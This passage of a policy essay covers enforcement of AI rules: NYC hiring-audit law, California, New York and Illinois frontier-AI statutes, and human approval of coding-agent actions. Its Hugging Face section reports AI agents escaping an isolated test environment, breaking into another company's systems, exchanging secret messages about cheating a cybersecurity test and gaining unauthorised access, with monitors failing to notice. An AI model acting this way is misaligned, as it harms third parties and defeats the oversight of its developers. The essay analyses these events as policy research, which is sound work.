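Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8, the four-fifths threshold. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below it. Several also said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. The low count in the collected reports could reflect selective posting, even-handed software, or both.

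One employer posted a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups and later took it down, but others had saved a copy. The employer did not answer when the researchers asked why it had removed the report. It may have done so because it had stopped using the software in the city.

If the auditors' accounts are accurate, the weak point differs from the one in Gujarat, where auditors chosen and paid by the factories reported false readings. Employers in New York also choose and pay their auditors, but some of these auditors apparently reported unfavorable results, which their clients then did not disclose. Better auditing would not get those results disclosed. The published ratios could also be wrong, and the study had no means of checking them. Employers usually rent the software, and neither they nor their auditors can normally inspect the vendor's system or training data.

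Employers have an understandable reason to keep a bad result private. Posting it satisfies the city but gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue for discrimination, and no federal body has promised to protect employers who publish. The expected-penalty model, with some invented figures, shows how a company lawyer might see the choice. Suppose an employer that publishes nothing has a 1 percent chance of a full year's maximum penalty of $547,500, for an expected cost of $5,475. If publishing a poor ratio would add 5 percentage points to the chance of a lawsuit costing $2 million, the expected cost of publishing is $100,000. Publishing would be cheaper only if the chance of a penalty exceeded about 18 percent.

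Employers can also fairly object that the comparison is one-sided, because no law requires them to publish the impact ratios of their human recruiters. A company might replace recruiters whose decisions gave a ratio of 0.6 with software that gave 0.75, and the published figure would make it look worse than a competitor that had measured nothing. A low ratio is also not proof of illegal discrimination. An employer can defend a tool by showing that it measures something the job requires and that a less discriminatory method would not suffice.

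The legal risk has changed since the students' survey. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. New York State, by contrast, added disparate impact to its human rights law that December, although its courts had already accepted such claims. A New York employer with a poor ratio is now less likely to face action by federal agencies but can still face claims under state law.

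Staying silent does not remove the legal risk either. The National Law Review's *AI Employment Law* calls *Mobley v. Workday* the leading case on who is liable for automated hiring. A man who had sent more than 150 applications through Workday's platform alleged that its software discriminated by age, and in 2025 a federal court conditionally allowed the age claims to proceed on behalf of a group. Local Law 144 requires no figures on age, so even a perfect bias audit would not have addressed his complaint.

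Lawyers' advice reflects both dangers. DLA Piper urges employers to get a compliant audit and post it, but suggests having outside lawyers review existing audits under legal privilege, which can keep their findings confidential. An employer that follows this advice may correct faults that outsiders would not learn about.

### Two reviews of the same 32 companies

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a report on the department's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, describes the report's methods and findings. They work for a consultancy that advises employers on bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with DLA Piper's on the main points.

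The department relied mostly on complaints, and the Comptroller's staff tested how these were handled by calling the city's 311 helpline. According to DLA Piper, 75 percent of the test calls about hiring software were misrouted and never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The department had not looked into why it received so few complaints. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post by an IT company, puts the total at two complaints in two years, but the other two accounts do not give this figure.

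Even a perfect helpline would probably have received few calls, because rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved, let alone how much it affected the decision. The notice is supposed to provide that information, so an employer that posts no notice also makes a complaint less likely.

The department had separately reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting. The department had not used its own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

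The second review checked the department's work but not the auditors', because it did not retest the hiring software. The 17 findings were only potential violations, and one company could account for several.

The choice of companies mattered more than the number of violations, because all 32 came from lists of employers that had published audits. Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled the lists. The department therefore checked employers that had at least tried to comply and did not check those that had posted nothing. A cautious lawyer might conclude that publishing an imperfect audit was riskier than publishing none.

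Sources disagree about whether the department could have pursued the silent employers. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave it no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that it could act without a complaint but rarely did. Both may be partly right, because officials can search websites and follow up on news of lawsuits even if they cannot demand a company's internal records.

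### The city since the audit

The department replied that it had seen no evidence of widespread noncompliance, and said it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, check whether employers renewed their audits each year, consult the technology office and ask for demonstrations of the software. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violators without them, or to investigate fully the possible violations the Comptroller had found, so employers that disclosed nothing were left largely alone.

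The department has since become more aggressive in other fields. *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that Sam Levine, a former federal consumer-protection official, became commissioner early in the year. In September he announced a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. The same month, the delivery company DoorDash agreed to pay $131.5 million over alleged violations of the city's delivery worker laws. In the autumn the department warned companies against harmful uses of algorithms, and in October it proposed a rule that would stop companies from blaming their technology for breaches of consumer law.

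WilmerHale lists Local Law 144 among the laws that the department enforces against harmful algorithms. It reports no penalties under that law, though some may have been imposed. The City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how automated hiring tools affect employees. The new division has the skills to examine hiring software, but it would first have to find the employers who use it.

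## Safety duties of the largest AI developers

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law for frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The laws are meant to prevent catastrophes, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Regulators can identify frontier developers far more easily than New York City can identify the users of hiring software.

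Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025 and presented it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The law applies to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same core template, including similar definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

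### What each regime requires

The European Union's AI Act sets its own duties for general-purpose models. The heaviest apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The table also includes early versions of two 2025 California bills and a voluntary accord between the White House and six companies.

| Regime | Main duties | Who checks | Maximum penalty for the developer | Start |
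|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents | No routine inspection; the Attorney General can sue | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California's | An office in the Department of Financial Services; the Attorney General can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
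| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to California's, plus a yearly independent audit | An auditor hired by the developer; the Attorney General can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 |
| EU AI Act (systemic-risk models) | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, keep it secure, report serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
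| California SB 813 (2025 proposal) | Optional safety certification | Private bodies approved by the state | None for staying out | Proposal |
| California AB 1405 (2025 proposal) | AI auditors join a public register | A state agency | None; the duty falls on auditors | Proposal |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an external auditor, a board committee | The companies and their auditors | None | September 2026 |

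Certification under SB 813 was voluntary, but the bill originally offered certified developers a defence against some lawsuits, which would have made the certificate valuable. Neither bill had made audits mandatory in California by July 2026, when the law firm Latham & Watkins wrote that California and New York law had no equivalent to Illinois's audit requirement.

The American fines are small for companies of this size. Suppose a developer has revenue of $20 billion a year, or about $385 million a week. If a safety test delays a model and the company loses 1 percent of one week's revenue, the loss is about $3.8 million. California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, so in the expected-penalty model the developer would save money by skipping the test even if the state were certain to catch it. The EU's maximum for the same company would be $600 million.

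A single release could involve several violations. The law firm Steptoe notes that a developer that breaks the law may lose its users' goodwill in addition to any fine.

### Rules that the developer writes

SB 53 requires a large AI developer to write, publish and follow its own safety framework, which must explain how it assesses catastrophic risks and what it will do about them. The Attorney General can seek a penalty if the developer fails to do so. The findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) describe the aim as more transparency and accept that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care.

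Suppose one developer promises in its framework that outside experts will test every new model for two weeks before release, while another promises only to consider outside testing. If the first developer allows only one week of testing, it breaks the law. The second can decide against outside testing every time without breaking its promise. In a smog check, by contrast, the government sets the limit, and a car that exceeds it should fail whatever its manufacturer promised.

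SB 53 therefore targets decoupling, because it penalises a developer whose practice differs from its published policy. But it also gives developers a reason to promise less or write vaguely, as Meyer and Rowan would have expected. A developer can also change its framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. A company that finds a safeguard too expensive could therefore lawfully weaken its framework before changing its practice.

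There is a reasonable case for this approach, because nobody has an agreed measure of catastrophic AI risk like grams of pollution per mile, and a fixed threshold might be out of date within a year. The laws also restrict what a developer may leave out. In Illinois, the framework must cover risk assessment, safeguards, cybersecurity, internal governance, outside evaluations and the risks of using models inside the company, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Publication lets outsiders compare frameworks and criticise weak ones, but the law does not make a company improve a weak framework that covers the required subjects.

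The duties in the EU's AI Act are closer to an external standard. A developer must assess and reduce systemic risks regardless of what it has promised, so it could break the law even while fully following its own framework. But the Act sets no numerical limit on risk, so officials must still judge how much reduction is enough.

California's lawmakers softened SB 53 before passing it. An analysis for the California Legislature lists amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and excused false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Another amendment exempted risk assessments of models used internally from the public disclosure rules. Developers send summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential.

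### An auditor for the framework

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move away from relying on documents that developers write about themselves.

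The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer and checks whether the developer has complied with its own framework. According to the technology supplier Carahsoft, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, and the state's emergency agency and the Attorney General also receive the results. A developer therefore can't lawfully withhold a bad audit, as some employers apparently did under New York City's hiring law.

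Under the Illinois law, the developer still hires the auditor, the arrangement that produced false readings in Gujarat. The ban on a financial interest presumably stops an auditor from owning the developer's shares, but an auditor can still hope for next year's contract. There are also few frontier developers, so an audit firm that loses one as a client could lose a large part of its business in this field. Publication gives the auditor some protection if outsiders can spot a careless report, though redactions make that harder.

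Even an honest audit checks only whether a developer follows its safety framework. If the framework promises little, the auditor may correctly report full compliance by a developer that takes few precautions. Staff may also be more careful than usual during a yearly audit, as hospital staff are during a survey. Good records of past tests and alerts could reduce this problem, since it is harder to make a whole year look good than a single week.

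### What an ISO 42001 certificate attests

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) write in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the certificates cover model development as well as products. They explain that the standard's auditors check whether management processes exist, but not whether staff understand what they are building.

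A certifier can confirm, for example, that a company has a policy on AI risk, has put someone in charge of it and has a procedure for reviewing problems, but does not certify that a particular model is safe or that its test environment will contain it.

If a company requires an engineer to approve every change to its code, a certifier could find the written rule and a record of approvals even if the engineers had not read the code. Those approvals would be weak evidence of human oversight. This is a realistic possibility, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75 percent of their new code, and Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher who said he barely looks at raw code anymore. One researcher's remark does not establish how common this is, and automated tests may catch errors that people miss.

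Preparing for certification may still help a company notice that nobody is responsible for a particular risk. Of the four meanings of compliance, the certificate is reasonable evidence of adoption and weaker evidence of practice.

### The White House accord

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary AI accord with the Trump administration in September 2026. Officials met the companies on 3 December to set dates, according to the broadcaster CNA. Each company agreed that by 31 December 2026 it would form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety and announce a process for introducing internal controls. Those controls should, among other things, prevent models from gaining access to computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance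 by the same day.

The accord is faster than the state laws on auditing, since its deadline for hiring an auditor falls a year before the Illinois audit duty begins. It also deals directly with models that break into other systems. But a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline, and hiring an auditor on 30 December meets the milestone even if the auditor has little access or expertise.

With no penalty, the companies' reasons to comply are their reputations, their own concern about safety and perhaps a wish to avoid stricter laws. Such reasons have had mixed results with earlier voluntary commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on commitments they had made since 2023. The average company earned slightly more than half of the available points, while OpenAI earned 83 percent. For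 the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, the average was 17 percent. That score probably reflects secrecy as well as poor performance, because the researchers used public evidence and a company may protect its weights well without explaining how.

### A dispute over the wording of a framework

An early complaint under SB 53 shows how hard it can be to tell whether a developer has broken its own rules. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required additional safeguards against the model itself acting against the company's intentions.

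OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the wording of its framework ambiguous and said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act independently over long periods. It did not think this model could do so.

OpenAI may well have described its original intention accurately, but it had written the rule, assessed the model and then explained what the rule meant. Outsiders could read the framework but could not easily repeat the assessment. A court could settle the rule's meaning, but only if the Attorney General chose to bring the case. Clear thresholds would leave a developer less room for this defence, which is another reason a cautious lawyer might prefer vague ones.

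### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own, in an environment meant to be isolated. Hundreds of the agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. An independent review found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 secret messages about how to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that one of the models involved had not been released to the public.

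OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. It later called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger controls and better-isolated test environments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

The agents escaped containment, and monitoring also failed. OpenAI has said that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has testified to Congress that many frontier developers mostly use other AI systems to monitor models under test, or rely on written instructions to restrain them. Neither method guarantees that a person will notice an escape in time.

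State officials nevertheless said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's threshold for a reportable incident, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under the Act, a developer has to report a loss of control if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack apparently caused neither. A developer also has to report a model that deceives it to get round its controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. One of the late amendments had narrowed the reporting rules by restricting some categories of incident to those that caused harm.

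A threshold based on injuries spares developers from reporting every minor fault, but it excludes near misses, which could warn officials before anyone is hurt. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Newsom should have signed SB 1047, Wiener's broader 2024 bill, instead of vetoing it.

An incident can fall below the reporting threshold and still involve a breach of SB 53. If a developer committed in its framework to using a particular safeguard during internal testing and staff left it out, the developer would have broken its own rules even if nobody was hurt. Outsiders would struggle to discover the omission, partly because the summaries of internal risk assessments are confidential.

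### California's claims against OpenAI

Several states sought answers from OpenAI after the attack. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). That same week, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI, alleging that it had broken California's anti-hacking law. The nonprofit asked for a court order to stop OpenAI's technology from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI said the suit was "completely without merit".

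Bonta filed the state's own suit on 16 November 2026. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. It alleges that the company deliberately removed or omitted protections while training and testing experimental models, despite telling the public that testing was strictly controlled and constantly overseen. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. No court has ruled on these allegations.

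The first claim falls under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and allowed agents into other organisations' systems without permission. Under this claim, a company could be liable for a reassuring public statement that did not match its practice, whether or not the statement appeared in a safety framework.

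The second claim is that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, which in California must affect a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI could respond that the attack hit one company and that a risk of future attacks is not itself a public harm. The state's case will be stronger if it can prove other incidents affected many people.

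OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. Its spokesman told the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a way to identify agents that act against its instructions or goals. Because of those reports, much of what happened in July is not in serious dispute. The parties disagree about whether OpenAI should have foreseen it, whether its public statements were deceptive and whether its testing amounts to a nuisance.

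### The 80 incidents

Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK notes that these are the company's own reports, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor escapes, but others sound more serious. The state alleges that agents obtained non-public data from Australian government websites and gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

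The count is also weak evidence of how OpenAI compares with its competitors, because a developer that monitors its agents closely will find more escapes than one that does not. The developer must then decide whether to report them, which may give prosecutors evidence against it. Employers in New York City faced a similar choice when they decided whether to publish a bias audit with poor results.

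Johnson reports the state's allegation that OpenAI withheld "the full universe of incidents" and answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General. A court may be able to decide who is right by ordering the company to produce its records, a power that the public and most outside researchers lack.

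### Why the suit rests on older laws

The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance. It does not cite SB 53, and neither the Associated Press nor CBS News mentions SB 53 in describing the claims. California has not brought the suit as a direct action for violating SB 53, but that law could still play a part because the Unfair Competition Law allows claims based on breaches of other statutes.

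The older laws probably suit the state's aims better than SB 53. Under SB 53, the state would have to identify a particular duty or promise that OpenAI had broken, and the remedy would be a civil penalty. In this suit, the state wants the court to make OpenAI use monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

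The state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted the 80 incidents as one violation each and penalised both named OpenAI companies for all of them, the total would be $400,000, less than SB 53's maximum for a single violation. The total could be far higher if the court counted each misled customer separately. The order could affect OpenAI more than the penalties, because a judge would then decide what safeguards its tests need, and the company could not relax them by editing its framework.

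## Safety steps left to the people who use AI

The laws for frontier developers bind a handful of companies, but some precautions fall to the people using the AI. A programmer may have to approve each command before an AI agent runs it. An official may have to check an AI system's recommendation before acting on it, and an employee may have to keep confidential files out of tools the employer has not approved. Of these precautions, lawmakers have mainly made checking recommendations a legal duty. Command approval is a product feature, and employers set the rules on tools. Each precaution depends on one person paying attention during ordinary work, usually with nobody watching.

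### Approving an agent's actions

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, can edit files, run commands and fetch web pages. Until August 2026, by default it asked the user for permission before running a command or changing a file. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) points out that such requests matter because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code.

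Users accepted 93 percent of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 percent according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests turned off, and 62 percent of users had at some point turned them off or told the program to stop asking about a type of command.

A 97 percent approval rate does not prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless and even an attentive user would approve them. But users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude presented before starting work. This contrast only suggests carelessness, since users may reject a plan simply because they dislike the approach.

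Many developers also say they don't read AI agents' permission requests carefully. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. About 48 percent said they read the requests carefully, 34 percent said they skimmed them and 21 percent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that checking everything defeats the point of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

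Disbelief in the danger explains little of this. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers, and 64 percent said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure was 70 percent among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, and 43 percent among those who reported none. Heavy users may hear of more incidents and also approve more requests without review, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more unreviewed approvals than others for six of the seven types of action. The survey was not representative, but inconvenience and habit fit these answers better than ignorance does. As with hand hygiene, much of the failure is probably unintentional.

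### What testers let through

To tell whether people approve requests attentively or by reflex, researchers can insert a request that nobody should approve. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who thought they were taking part in a general coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing harmful. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6 percent of the time. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

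Anthropic also ran the same commands through a separate AI model that automatically decides whether to block an action. The model blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent. Testers stopped only six of the commands that the model let through, so requiring both to approve would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

The exact numbers are open to doubt. Anthropic was testing a product that it was about to make the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than developers whose own files were at risk. But they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. The decline over a session could partly reflect who reached 50 prompts, since people who click quickly get there sooner. Even so, the true detection rate would have to be several times the measured rate for approval to be a reliable safeguard.

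People did better in a simulation reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through an imaginary day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of these overreaching actions. They had only 18 requests to review, all in plain language, whereas Anthropic's testers faced technical commands and sometimes dozens of prompts.

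Another reason Yan's figure is hard to interpret is that users sometimes welcome actions outside the task. In that group, 30 of the 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Some of the approvals that Yan counts as failures were probably deliberate decisions by users who liked the idea.

### Do experienced users supervise in other ways?

Anthropic has argued that counting approvals is the wrong way to measure how well users oversee an AI agent. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in over 40 percent. But the experienced users also stopped the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic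 interprets this to mean that beginners approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

This is plausible, and it resembles how people supervise a competent colleague. However, users mostly interrupt to get the work right. When Anthropic used Claude to sort the reasons for interruptions, the most common was that the user wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent). In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 percent of developers said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task, and 34 percent because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

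A person may also interrupt an agent too late to prevent an irreversible action. Anthropic estimates that 0.8 percent of the actions agents take through its public interface are irreversible, so people can usually repair the damage. But the longest turns last more than 45 minutes, and nobody is likely to be watching closely during them.

Wu and colleagues found no evidence that developers who gave agents more freedom made greater use of other safeguards, as would be expected if experienced users had simply moved their attention elsewhere. Greater autonomy went with more unreviewed approvals in 48 of the 77 combinations they tested, and with greater use of safeguards in none of 110. Developers who carefully reviewed the finished code were not clearly more careful about approving actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 percent often approved some type of action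 without close review, compared with 67 percent of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Experienced users may well steer agents better, but there is little evidence that they are better at catching a dangerous command.

Anthropic concludes that governments should not require people to approve every action an AI agent takes, because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since it sells the agents and reports that business customers who let them run with fewer interruptions complete about 25 percent more code changes. Its advice is still probably right, because such a law could produce a complete log of approvals from people who catch only one dangerous command in seven.

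### Article 14 and the duty to oversee

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes software for choosing job applicants. The provider must supply the system so that the people assigned to oversee it can understand its abilities and limits, monitor it and interpret its output correctly. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, these people must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's recommendations.

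The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. For AI built into products, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm VdA.

Making people aware of a bias is much easier than getting them to resist it. A training course or an on-screen warning could tell a recruiter about automation bias without helping her notice that the software has wrongly rejected someone. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) treats awareness as one part of effective oversight, but an inspector would still need a standard for judging whether oversight is effective.

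Ordinary records would not show whether a recruiter checks the software's recommendations. Suppose two recruiters each review 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. The first accepts them all, so she agrees with the software 100 percent of the time. The second catches half the errors and makes none of her own, so she agrees 97.5 percent of the time. She prevents 25 bad decisions, but an inspector who looked only at agreement rates would barely see the difference and might attribute it to the recruiters having had different applicants.

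Research on programmers gives some reason to expect that people will rely too much on AI. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. An eye-tracking study cited by Salerno and colleagues found that developers looked longer at code labelled as AI-generated but did not review it more thoroughly overall. The amount of code that AI produces makes the problem worse. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69 percent of respondents agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents' output, and about half found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible. Programmers can at least run the code to see whether it works, whereas a recruiter may never learn how a rejected applicant would have performed.

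### Ben Green's objection

Green (2021) examined 40 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found that they rest on the untested assumption that people can do the job. The evidence he reviewed suggests that they cannot. He argues that such policies therefore do harm as well as failing to help. An agency can adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm and reassure the public by pointing to the official who signs off each decision, without correcting the algorithm. If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that official.

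The formal safeguard protects the organisation's reputation whatever staff do in practice, which is consistent with Meyer and Rowan's account. Green wants to move the burden to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

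Weak review is better than none if the agency would have used the algorithm anyway, because a reviewer who catches one error in seven still helps the person affected by it. But Green argues that a bad system may be accepted because review is promised, and in that case the comparison should be with a better system or with no algorithm. His evidence predates current AI models, which make different mistakes and give more fluent explanations. I would guess that fluent explanations don't make a tired reviewer more sceptical, and one merit of Green's proposal is that it requires somebody to find out.

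### Rules about AI at work

Employers commonly list the AI tools that staff may use and forbid them to put confidential material into any others, for fear that the data will leave the company. Many developers share this concern. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 62 percent said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and one interviewee was more comfortable when the company hosted the model on its own machines.

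People who say "never" may be describing their intentions more than their habits. In the other survey, 21 percent of developers said they often let agents read passwords or other sensitive files without close review. This figure does not measure rule-breaking, because the two surveys had different respondents and employers may have allowed some of that access.

An employer can enforce its rules inside the tools it has approved. Administrators can fix Claude Code's permission settings for a whole organisation, and one company, Garner Health, did so for all 550 employees. Those settings don't stop an employee from pasting a contract into a chatbot on his own phone. The company's logs won't show that he did, so only he will know.

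The obvious alternative is to ask staff, but they would probably overstate their compliance, as mask wearers did, and some do not know what the policy says. A list experiment would make it safer to admit a breach, but it would still miss breaches that employees do not recognise.

Penalties are a weak deterrent when detection is this unlikely. Making the approved method less annoying may do more to improve compliance, much as an igniter inside the lamp gave miners less reason to open it. The payroll company Gusto adopted Anthropic's automatic check because constant permission requests were pushing its engineers to bypass permission checks altogether.

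### Fewer prompts, automatic checks and safer defaults

Designers can start by requiring the user's approval only for actions that matter. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientists in which agents may freely edit files inside the user's project but must ask before writing anywhere else in the home directory. Otherwise an agent could edit its own configuration and so change the rules on what it may do.

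The approval requests that remain should be understandable. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports and found that automatic approval played a part in 80 and uninformative requests in 31. A request may name a routine-looking script without showing what the script will do to the user's files. Salerno and colleagues recommend showing what an action will do and whether the user can undo it. They also warn against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only reflect fatigue.

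Fewer approval requests do not guarantee better decisions. Yan let one group write standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. The requests they received fell from 18 to about 11, but they blocked only about 40 percent of the actions that went beyond the task. They had deferred most decisions by choosing "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when asked about out-of-task actions, they approved two-thirds of them. Some of this group joined after random assignment had ended, so the comparison is not fully randomized.

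Automatic checks take routine decisions away from the user. In Claude Code, reading files and editing those inside the project need no check. A fast filter screens most other actions, and a slower step reviews whatever the filter flags. The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence the result. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision returns to the user.

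In Anthropic's early tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary actions and missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. Employees had refused some of those 52 actions themselves, so a careful person can catch things the model might miss. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

In August 2026 Anthropic made the check the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. Users now have to opt out of the safeguard, whereas before they had to act repeatedly to make it work. The change probably protects inattentive users most. Careful users could be slightly worse off if they stop looking. Because everyone relies on the same check, a type of command it misses could get through for all of them.

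When a person must approve an AI agent's proposals, an organisation can test whether that person actually checks them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests planting wrong but harmless proposals, which are blocked from taking effect, and counting how many the reviewers catch. It also recommends tracking how quickly reviewers approve proposals and how often they refuse them. If reviewers approve without checking, the agent is in effect working with more independence than the firm's policy allows. A bank could run such tests on its staff every month, but a freelance programmer working alone has nobody to plant the errors.

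## Whether inspection can secure AI safety measures

Suppose inspection led 95 percent of the people or companies bound by an AI safety rule to comply. Whether that would be enough depends on how the harm grows with the number who do not comply.

### Three patterns of harm

Vehicle emissions add up, so each repair to a dirty car helps about as much as the last. If half the owners of dirty cars repair them, the city avoids about half of the pollution that repairs could have prevented.

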